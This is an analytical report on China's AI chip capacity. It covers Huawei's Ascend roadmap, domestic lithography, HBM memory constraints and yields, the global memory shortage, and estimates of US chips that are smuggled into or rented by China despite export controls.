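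Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, said in May 2026 that the company would make 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. According to Epoch AI, the target is to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by stacking layers of transistors and counting them all against the area of one layer. The transistors would still be 5–7 nm-class, so the chip would use more power and cost more than a true 1.4 nm chip, which TSMC plans to mass-produce in 2028 or 2029. Huawei projects that density will rise from 292 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030 to 400 million in 2031. Two layers of its current transistors would reach only about 310 million, so the increase probably requires a third layer or a denser layout. Export controls cover some of the tools for making the vertical connections a third layer would need.

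The Ascend 990, due around 2030, will be the first AI chip with LogicFolding. Nvidia will reportedly stack logic dies in its Feynman generation in 2028, and TSMC will make them on its 1.6 nm-class process. If both layers use that process, Feynman will have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with about 137 million for the Ascend 970. Nvidia's density advantage would then grow from about twofold to nearly fourfold. Feynman may instead combine a new process with an older one, which would shrink the advantage. Nvidia also misses dates, and its densest Rubin Ultra racks have reportedly slipped to 2028. But Feynman could be two years late and still arrive no later than the 990.

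### China's own lithography machines

China would not need most of these workarounds if it could build EUV machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported in August that China had a prototype but that it had not made any chips. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source, one of the machine's main components. The company claims that 90% of the parts are Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that the light source is three to five years from mass production. It produces 15 watts, while the light sources in ASML's production machines produce 250 watts or more, so each exposure would take at least 16 times as long. Even with a finished light source, China would still have to develop the mirrors, the moving stage and the rest of the machine.

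South Korean specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions are futile. He recalled the excitement over a Chinese DUV machine several years ago, but had not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

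The most careful public forecast comes from Low and colleagues, who base it on ASML's history. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but chipmakers began commercial production with them only in 2019, after ASML had worked for years with them and with suppliers that now number about 5,100. Low and colleagues conclude that forecasts of large-scale production with Chinese EUV machines should take the late 2030s as their starting point. Simple arithmetic gives a similar date. If China's prototype is about as advanced as ASML's 2006 tools were, and China also needs 13 years, commercial production would begin in 2039.

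China could develop EUV tools faster than ASML did, because it knows which technical approach worked and the state is paying for much of the effort. But ASML was able to buy parts from the world's best suppliers. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel expects "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV tools by 2030, while ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. These forecasts differ less than they appear to, because ASML's own tools spent 13 years in the pre-commercial stage.

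Chinese immersion DUV machines matter more this decade because they would let SMIC expand without Dutch licences. A Shanghai company, Aishengna, delivered its first five in 2026, and chip factories are now testing them for 28 nm production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). James puts Chinese output at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. Low and colleagues' estimates for large-scale 7 nm production with Chinese machines begin in the mid-2030s. Until then, SMIC's advanced production will depend on ASML machines.

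### Can larger systems make up for weaker chips?

Huawei says it intends to meet demand for computing with the process nodes available in mainland China by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, which went on sale in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Its peak 16-bit speed is about 1.8 times that of a rack of 72 Nvidia B200s, but it has more than five times as many chips and uses considerably more electricity for the same calculation. A customer with enough chips and power can therefore use a larger system to outperform Nvidia's.

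The Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 8,192 chips. It fills 128 racks and takes up 1,000 square metres, according to dig.watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. About 1,200 Nvidia B300s, or 17 racks, have the same peak 4-bit speed.

How well so many chips work together depends on the network. The network inside an Nvidia rack is non-blocking, meaning that all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they are sending it to. Huawei achieved the same with 384 chips, at less than half of Nvidia's speed per chip, but cannot do so with thousands. The SuperPoD instead has tiers. The lowest connects 64 chips within a rack, the next connects 16 racks into a group of 1,024 chips, and a further layer of switches connects eight of these groups. Neighbouring chips have a short, direct link, but data crossing the whole system makes several hops and shares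 each with other traffic.

Huawei advertises a bandwidth of about 1 terabyte per second for each chip in each direction, slightly more than the 0.9 terabytes per second in Nvidia's current racks. But this is the rate at which a chip can send data into the shared network, and a distant chip may receive it at a much lower rate. Huawei has not published measurements that would show the size of any slowdown, such as the total traffic that can pass between the two halves of the system.

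Nvidia's networks have tiers too, because data moves much more slowly between racks than inside them. A fair comparison is between a SuperPoD and 17 Nvidia racks joined by that slower network. Which is faster depends on the work. The SuperPoD suits mixture-of-experts models fairly well, because an operator can spread the experts over many chips so that each holds only a few, and the messages between chips are short. It is poorly suited to work in which every chip constantly exchanges large amounts of data with every other chip. Google also builds very large systems, connecting 9,216 of its TPUv7 chips in one.

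Huawei has to keep many parts of its clusters working at once. According to TechNode, a newer system with 4,096 Ascend 960 chips will use 5,500 optical units placed close to the chips instead of 40,000 separate modules. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts and that the system will be available 99.8% of the time. It had earlier announced a 960 system with 15,488 chips. The smaller system may be an additional product, or Huawei may have found the original size impractical.

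Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 of its AI computing systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne. It has not disclosed how many chips each one contains. If each had 384, the total would be about 384,000, which is plausible for a company that made 800,000 chips in 2025.

The number of chips Huawei can make still limits its clusters, however. Converge Digest lists a planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster with a speed of 524 exaFLOPS on 8-bit numbers. At one petaFLOP per second for each chip, it would need 524,000 chips, or about half of all the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A better network can only raise the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Even if Huawei's systems reached 100% of their peak, which is impossible, and Nvidia's stayed at 40%, Nvidia's 25-fold advantage in the compute it produces would only shrink to tenfold.

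### CANN and CUDA

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of software tools that dates from 2007. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, came out more than ten years later. According to Blablová and Rahman, developers described it in 2025 as poorly documented, buggy and prone to frequent crashes. Huawei had to send engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the Chinese speech-technology company iFlytek to help them convert code written for CUDA.

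Weaker software seems to cause a moderate loss of performance on a single chip. DeepSeek found that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance. That is 56% of the 910C's theoretical peak if the comparison is with the speed H100s reach in tests, or 79% if it is with their specified speed. H100s reach 70–75% of their own peak in large matrix multiplications. Blablová and Rahman note that large clusters of Huawei chips have done much worse, because the software must also divide the work, schedule communication and recover from failures.

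Huawei has been working on these weaknesses. The 950 has hardware support for the style of programming that CUDA uses, which makes it easier to adapt code written for Nvidia's chips. In 2025 Huawei also committed to making CANN open source and set up a technical committee to guide it, according to its *Ascend* (2025).

Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could plausibly become competitive. Nvidia improved CUDA partly because leading AI developers pushed its chips hard and exposed faults. Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to do the same with Huawei's, and because many of them publish their models, they may share more technical detail than American companies would. This process has not gone far yet. Huawei counted 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips in September 2026, and Chinese companies still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

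### Training models on Chinese chips

Training is harder on a cluster than inference. For inference, an operator can divide its chips into small groups that answer users separately, so a fault in one group does not affect the others. In a large training run, thousands of chips must finish each step together. If each chip failed once every five years, a run on 10,000 chips would lose one about every four and a half hours, and the software would have to restore the run from a saved copy each time.

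DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Of 130 Chinese language models in Epoch AI's database released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware.

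Training on Chinese chips is possible. iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on them, and the company followed it a year later with a reasoning model, Spark X1. Huawei has also trained its own models, but the runs it had disclosed by mid-2025 used only several thousand chips.

Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a run about ten times larger. If those chips are about as fast as the Ascend 950, they amount to 25,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a serious training run even at low utilisation. If the claim is true, Chinese software has improved a great deal since DeepSeek's failure. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, which may provide better evidence because Huawei designed that version for training as well as generating answers.

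## Why does high-bandwidth memory limit Chinese chip production?

Huawei can get far more logic dies than it can get memory to go with them. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910C chips in 2026 if it had HBM for every logic die, but about 300,000 with only Chinese HBM. They expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month of 7 nm-class and better chips in 2026. At 25 chips per wafer, as in the previous section's yield example, one month of that capacity would produce the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. SMIC has other customers, and its yields may be much worse than in the example, but it would still have a lot of capacity to spare.

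According to Patel and colleagues, the Chinese government asked US officials to relax the controls on HBM during the two countries' 2025 trade talks, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines. This is consistent with HBM limiting Chinese chip production.

### How manufacturers build a stack

HBM is a stack of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) dies. DRAM is the standard working memory in phones and computers. The manufacturer makes the dies on a wafer, etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon, and fills the holes with copper. The filled holes, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power between the dies. CXMT uses about 3,000 of them in each die, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026).

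Next, the manufacturer glues the wafer to a carrier so it won't break, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, and cuts it into dies. It then stacks eight or more dies on a base die, which handles communication with the processor, and usually joins the layers with tiny solder bumps. Thin dies warp easily, and the material that fills the gaps between them must carry heat away. TrendForce (2025) notes that one filling method conducts heat about twice as well as another, which significantly affects production speed and yield.

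A stack works only if every layer does. If each layer bonds correctly with probability p, the share of n-layer stacks that work is:

stack yield = pⁿ

If 99% of layers bond correctly, 92% of eight-layer stacks work, and 85% of 16-layer stacks. At 95%, the figures are 66% and 44%.

The dies also have to work before they are stacked, so manufacturers test them first and stack only those that pass. CXMT's yield is about 30% for making the dies and 70% for stacking them, according to HardverFokusz.hu, which cites a Reuters report. Without testing, only about one eight-layer stack in 15,000 would contain eight good dies (0.3⁸). When only good dies are stacked, the overall yield is 30% × 70%, or 21%, which is consistent with the figure of about 20% in the same report.

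Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, puts CXMT's yield at 20–30% and that of SK Hynix, the market leader, at about 70%. At a yield of 21%, CXMT has to make 38 dies for every working eight-layer stack, while SK Hynix needs 11 or 12. Taller stacks would be harder to make. If all of CXMT's stacking losses come from bonding individual layers, about 95.6% of its layers bond correctly, and only 59% of 12-layer stacks would survive stacking.

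Most of CXMT's yield losses therefore occur before stacking begins, although Tom's Hardware warned in January 2026 that stacking, bonding and warping could limit Chinese output even if the dies were good. CXMT already makes ordinary DRAM in large volumes, so its low yield on HBM dies may improve quickly.

Packaging causes further losses. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work.

### The 2024 stockpile

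Chinese companies postponed the shortage by buying foreign HBM before US export controls took effect. The US government announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate that Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million stacks in all, and that other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Samsung had spare stacks because it had failed to win orders for Western AI chips, and its customers had months of warning because US officials and the press had discussed the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) values the December shipments at about $1.4 billion, or $200 per stack.

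Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. An Ascend 910C takes eight stacks, and the older 910B takes four. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used the stockpile to make about 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs, which contain 6.1 million stacks. With an assumed packaging yield of 80%, Huawei used 7.6 million stacks to make them. That would leave 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 910Cs at the same yield.

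Epoch AI raises this figure by 150,000, to 430,000 chips, because Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which saved some of the stockpile for 2026. Epoch AI expects these chips to use up the stockpile before the end of the year. Patel and colleagues had expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Their forecast also left out chips with slower memory, which is the main reason it was so far below Epoch AI's 1.5 million.

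### Huawei's memory supply in 2026

The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of where Huawei gets the memory for its 2026 chips. The last two columns are the number of chips multiplied by each model's speed and memory bandwidth.

| Memory source | Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents | Total bandwidth (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1.2 |
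| Stockpile, including the part saved by smuggling in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | 1.0 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.3 |

Chinese HBM supplies only about 14% of the computing power. The stockpile supplies 38%, and Huawei will have to replace it in 2027.

If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR, half of the chips have no true HBM. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own HBM, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* pointed out that the company has not disclosed how the memory is made. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory common in phones. The 950PR's memory has the same capacity as the 910C's but half the bandwidth. In a picture that appears to show the chip, the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei also began mass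 production of the chip in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR.

The estimate for smuggled memory is the weakest of the four, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. SemiAnalysis has alleged that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. Epoch AI treats unusually high revenue in the two companies' monthly filings as smuggling revenue, converts it to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80% to Huawei. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed, since the companies' revenue had returned to normal, but they thought there could be others.

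The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. Each 950DT has four stacks of HBM, so 240,000 of them need nearly a million stacks. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relayed a Korean report that CXMT was still testing HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, and was unlikely to mass-produce it in 2026. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT began making HBM3E in small quantities in August. But in late October, Popa reported that CXMT still expected to need up to two months to start even limited production. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished AI chip, so wafers that CXMT starts in November will become chips in spring 2027.

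CXMT's HBM3E may also be slower than other companies' HBM3E. One of Reuters' sources said it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. The 950DT needs 1 terabyte per second from each stack. HBM3E can deliver about 1.2, but the HBM3 standard specifies only about 0.8.

### CXMT's expansion

CXMT's HBM production should grow quickly from this low base. Epoch AI uses the following SemiAnalysis estimates of the number of wafers a month that CXMT will use for HBM:

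| End of year | Wafers a month for HBM | Share of CXMT's DRAM capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% |

The 2026 row implies a total capacity of about 350,000 wafers a month, matching Notebookcheck's figure for the end of the year. CXMT therefore has far more DRAM capacity than it uses for HBM. To convert more of it to HBM, the company needs equipment to make the vertical connections and stack the dies. It would also have to make less ordinary memory, which Chinese phone and computer makers need.

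Export controls slow this conversion but do not prevent it. They cover etching machines from the American company Lam Research and tools for filling the vertical connections with copper, but not etching machines from Japan's Tokyo Electron. They also restrict newer stacking machines from the Korean company Hanmi, but Patel and colleagues argue that CXMT can use older ones more slowly without adding much to its costs. Patel and colleagues also report that CXMT stockpiled several years' worth of tools in 2024.

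Huawei's chip output will lag behind these wafer figures. CXMT reaches each figure only at the end of the year, and chips take another five months to finish. Together, these delays reduce Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Other Chinese designers also want the memory, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028. It also assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's HBM, which it expects to be a tenth of CXMT's. On these assumptions, Chinese HBM would support about one million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

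### How the gap shifts from memory to chip performance

Nvidia's lead over Huawei in computing power equals its lead in usable HBM multiplied by its lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM. Epoch AI estimates both ratios. It counts only Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM, so the resulting gap is much larger than the 25-fold gap in total output.

- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197.
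- In 2028, it has 11 times as much usable HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte: 11 × 9 ≈ 99.

Figures from earlier sections roughly reproduce the 2.7 ratio. Nvidia's average 2026 chip provides 3.9 H100-equivalents of compute. If it carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, as the B300 does, it provides 0.0135 H100-equivalents per gigabyte. A 950DT provides half an H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI assumes that those made in 2026 carry 96 gigabytes, which gives 0.0052 per gigabyte. The Nvidia chip therefore provides 2.6 times as much compute per gigabyte.

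The memory ratio falls because CXMT and XMC are expanding faster than Nvidia's suppliers and should improve their yields. The other ratio rises because Nvidia will have moved most of its production to Rubin Ultra, a much faster chip. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia in 2026, and enough logic dies to use it, the gap would shrink from 197-fold to 2.7-fold. In 2028 the same change would still leave Nvidia nine times ahead. More memory will therefore help Huawei less over time, although the memory shortage will still be slightly the larger of its two problems in 2028, with a ratio of 11 against 9.

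The ninefold figure is uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory Rubin Ultra will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. Early reports said 1 terabyte, and more recent ones say Nvidia is considering as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is scarce. At the same speed, the advantage per gigabyte would be about 12-fold with 192 gigabytes and little more than twofold with 1 terabyte. In the 1-terabyte case, the overall gap would be about 25-fold. Epoch AI's own range is similar, with a gap of more than 20-fold even at the end most favourable to Huawei.

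Huawei does better when compared on memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating answers. In 2026 Nvidia has 71 times as much total bandwidth, almost entirely because Huawei has less memory, since Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte. By 2028 Nvidia has 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte, but the gap in total bandwidth narrows to 32-fold.

### Can Huawei get around the shortage?

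Huawei could smuggle more HBM, but even a very large amount would leave it far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI tests an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, which is only 11% of Nvidia's. At $15 per gigabyte, the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, enough to buy about 2.7 billion gigabytes, or 13 times the whole 2024 stockpile. That is also more than the entire 2025 HBM market, which Micron put at $35 billion. The real cost would probably be higher, because Chinese companies already pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels, according to Popa.

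Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a smaller scale could still help Huawei a great deal. An amount equal to its Chinese supply would double its output of chips that use HBM. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that HBM is unusually easy to control because only a handful of companies need to buy it separately from finished chips. It proposes allowing sales only to approved chip designers.

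Huawei already uses slower memory in the 950PR and could put it in more chips. But chips with slower memory are much better at processing prompts than at generating answers, and a developer needs both. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for large-scale inference and for training leading models with modern reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Huawei's published plans do not include slower memory in later chips, though a severe shortage could change them.

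A third possibility is to put less HBM in each chip. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is already doing this with the 950DT, which comes in versions with 144 and 96 gigabytes. The smaller version probably uses four eight-layer stacks instead of four 12-layer ones, and Huawei lists the same bandwidth for both. The same number of memory dies can then supply 50% more chips, and the shorter stacks have better yields. But each chip can hold less of a model and serve fewer users at once. If Huawei cut the memory per chip much further, it would need more logic dies for each gigabyte, and SMIC's output could become the limit.

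Developers can also change their models to need less memory. For example, storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves both the space it takes up and the time needed to read it. Such methods would let Chinese companies do more with the chips they have. But American companies can use the same methods, so the ratio between the two countries' computing power would probably stay about the same.

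### The worldwide memory shortage

American companies are short of memory too, though they have a far larger supply. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI. They could get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but they couldn't get more HBM this way because almost nobody else was buying it. The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

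HBM also takes capacity away from other memory. Each gigabyte of HBM requires three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, according to CNAS, and some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. Memory makers were poorly prepared because they had cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. The industry has long tended to build too many factories in good years. It had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three main ones, and the survivors are cautious about expanding.

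SK Hynix's results show how strong memory sellers' position has become. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports a quarterly operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion, an 80% margin. The company plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on new capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025 but less than half of that quarter's profit.

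Buyers are reserving memory years ahead. In August, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported that manufacturers had finished many of their negotiations over 2027 supplies. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026) reports that the company describes itself as sold out through 2029, presumably counting less formal commitments as well. Micron has sold at least $150 billion of memory in advance, and Samsung has sold all of its 2027 HBM, according to *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report.

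New factories will take time to ease the shortage. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, expects SK Hynix's new plants in the United States and South Korea to bring little relief before late 2027 (*The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*). Micron's should open in 2027 or 2028, according to Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage*. Roach (2026) reports in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* that the company's chief executive expects the shortage to be worst in 2027 and thinks it could last until 2030. SK Hynix benefits when customers believe this and sign long contracts, but its forecast for 2027 fits the opening dates of the new plants.

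Memory and TSMC's production capacity both constrain American chip supply. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief operating officer named memory as the bottleneck, while a Broadcom executive said TSMC's capacity had become a bottleneck. SemiAnalysis describes a shortage of both advanced logic and memory, with TSMC's 3 nm process among the worst bottlenecks. So even with unlimited HBM, Nvidia could not expand as fast as its customers would like.

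The same shortage affects Chinese designers more severely. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose, according to Popa. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, gives China's memory shortage as a reason for CXMT to begin production while most of its output is still faulty. With prices this high, CXMT can probably sell even expensive stacks, and starting early gives its engineers a chance to improve the yield. High prices for ordinary DRAM should also help pay for its new factories, since it has 10% of global DRAM revenue.

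SK Hynix's shares lost about half their value between mid-2026 and late October, partly because investors feared a fall in American AI spending. Such a fall would quickly leave memory makers with spare stacks, as Samsung had in 2024, and a stronger reason to look for other buyers. Whether that memory reached China would depend mainly on how well the United States and South Korea enforced the controls.

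## How much American hardware do Chinese companies reach despite export controls?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought American chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China, three times that of all the H20s Nvidia sold there legally. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad, but cloud companies do not publish how many. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts large rentals. Its effect will depend on enforcement and on whether the policy lasts. The US government has reversed its position on chip sales to China several times.

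### Legal sales since 2022

The earliest US controls applied to manufacturing equipment and to particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), known as BIS, added broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later. The rules have changed repeatedly since then:

| Date | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
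| October 2022 | The US restricts chips that exceed limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of links between chips | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which have slower links |
| October 2023 | The US drops the test for links, so arithmetic speed alone can rule out a chip | Nvidia designs the H20, which has much slower arithmetic |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20 | Legal H20 sales stop |
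| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restriction | China restricts H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | The US agrees to consider licences for the H200 case by case | Nvidia restarts H200 production for China |
| November 2026 | The US restricts large rentals to Chinese companies abroad | Nvidia reportedly halts server shipments to four Asian countries |

China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, with the computing power of around 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). An H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so this means about 1.5 million chips at roughly $12,000 each.

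Those chips are much more useful for generating answers than the H100-equivalent figure suggests, because each H20 has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, slightly more than an H100. Together, the H20s have about 5.9 million terabytes per second, or one and a half times the total for all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The H200 is a far stronger chip for training, with nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed. Until January 2026, the US government's default was to refuse licences to sell it to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) then introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, exceeds both limits.

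No reliable public figure exists for how many H200s have reached Chinese buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that the company was restarting production for customers in China, according to a photo caption in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). A month later, Epoch AI still considered the effect on legal shipments uncertain. By then Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest legal source of computing power, so deliveries had probably been modest.

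### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Large smuggling schemes usually begin with an apparently legal sale. A company outside China orders servers from a manufacturer such as Supermicro, supposedly for its own use, and brokers then send them on to China. Epoch AI estimates total smuggling in two ways, by counting chips that left legal supply chains and by estimating sales in China's unofficial market.

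For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. These describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and two cases account for almost 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites.

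Some of these chips may not have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers there, although prosecutors seem to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion arrived. Epoch AI therefore discounts the alleged amounts, then scales the result up for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the total, which gives an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

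For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters have found dozens of dealers, whose sales range from a few chips at a time to orders of 2,000. After adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, Epoch AI estimates a total of about 700,000. Combining the two estimates produces the median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

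The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI based it partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because no one knows the rate for chips. The first estimate would be two and a half times larger if investigators had found only 10% of the smuggling, and less than a third as large if they had found 80%. The dealer estimate also partly relies on an earlier model by the think tank CNAS. The low end of the range is better supported because it is close to the number of chips in documented allegations, though courts have yet to test most of these.

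C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. The number of chips is tiny, but the records identify the final users, whereas in most smuggling cases investigators can trace the hardware only as far as a broker.

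### What trade statistics can reveal

Selling restricted American chips is legal in China, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, while exporters have a strong reason to hide them from officials in their own countries. A smuggled server may therefore appear in China's import statistics but not in the exporting country's export statistics.

Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling. Some of these may be the missing Megaspeed chips, since the company's data centres are in Malaysia, so adding the 180,000 to the 660,000 could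 count some chips twice.

Such differences can arise without smuggling. Malaysian goods that travel through a port in Singapore can appear in Malaysia's statistics as exports to Singapore and in China's as imports from Malaysia. Importers and exporters may also value the same goods differently. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Epoch AI describes the pattern as consistent with smuggling, but proving it would require evidence from individual shipments.

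*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, reports a much larger mismatch. The server imports that China attributes to Taiwan are worth 75 times the server exports that Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of this gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it is sending the product. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The ratio therefore shows that many servers reach China indirectly, but these could include ordinary servers shipped through Hong Kong, for example.

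Prices are better evidence that the trade includes restricted chips. Nanos and colleagues divide the value of the Indonesian and Malaysian trade by the number of units and calculate an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, even though the category includes cheap servers without AI chips. Eight B300s at $40,000 each would cost $320,000 before the rest of the server, so a high share of the units are probably AI servers. But the average price doesn't show which chips they contain. The average also rose sharply in 2026, after the US began considering H200 licences, so some of the servers may have been legal.

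Nanos and colleagues conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has ended up in China. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in data centres with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This is about twice Epoch AI's median of 660,000, but it includes nearly one more year of smuggling. SemiAnalysis also finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in the public statistics for 2026. At the Supermicro price, that would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, which would bring Epoch AI's median to about 1.3 million.

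The two estimates are compatible, although the 1.5-gigawatt figure rests partly on private data that outsiders cannot check. If that figure is roughly right, China has received more computing power from smugglers than Huawei will produce in 2026. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, which would not appear in the Malaysian figures.

### Renting chips abroad

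Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent as many American chips as it could pay for, including models that Nvidia could not sell in China. The controls applied to shipments of hardware, and a rented chip stays in its data centre while the customer uses it over the internet. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that customers faced no cap even on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that cloud companies do not disclose how much Chinese customers rent to the public or, as far as its author knows, to the US government.

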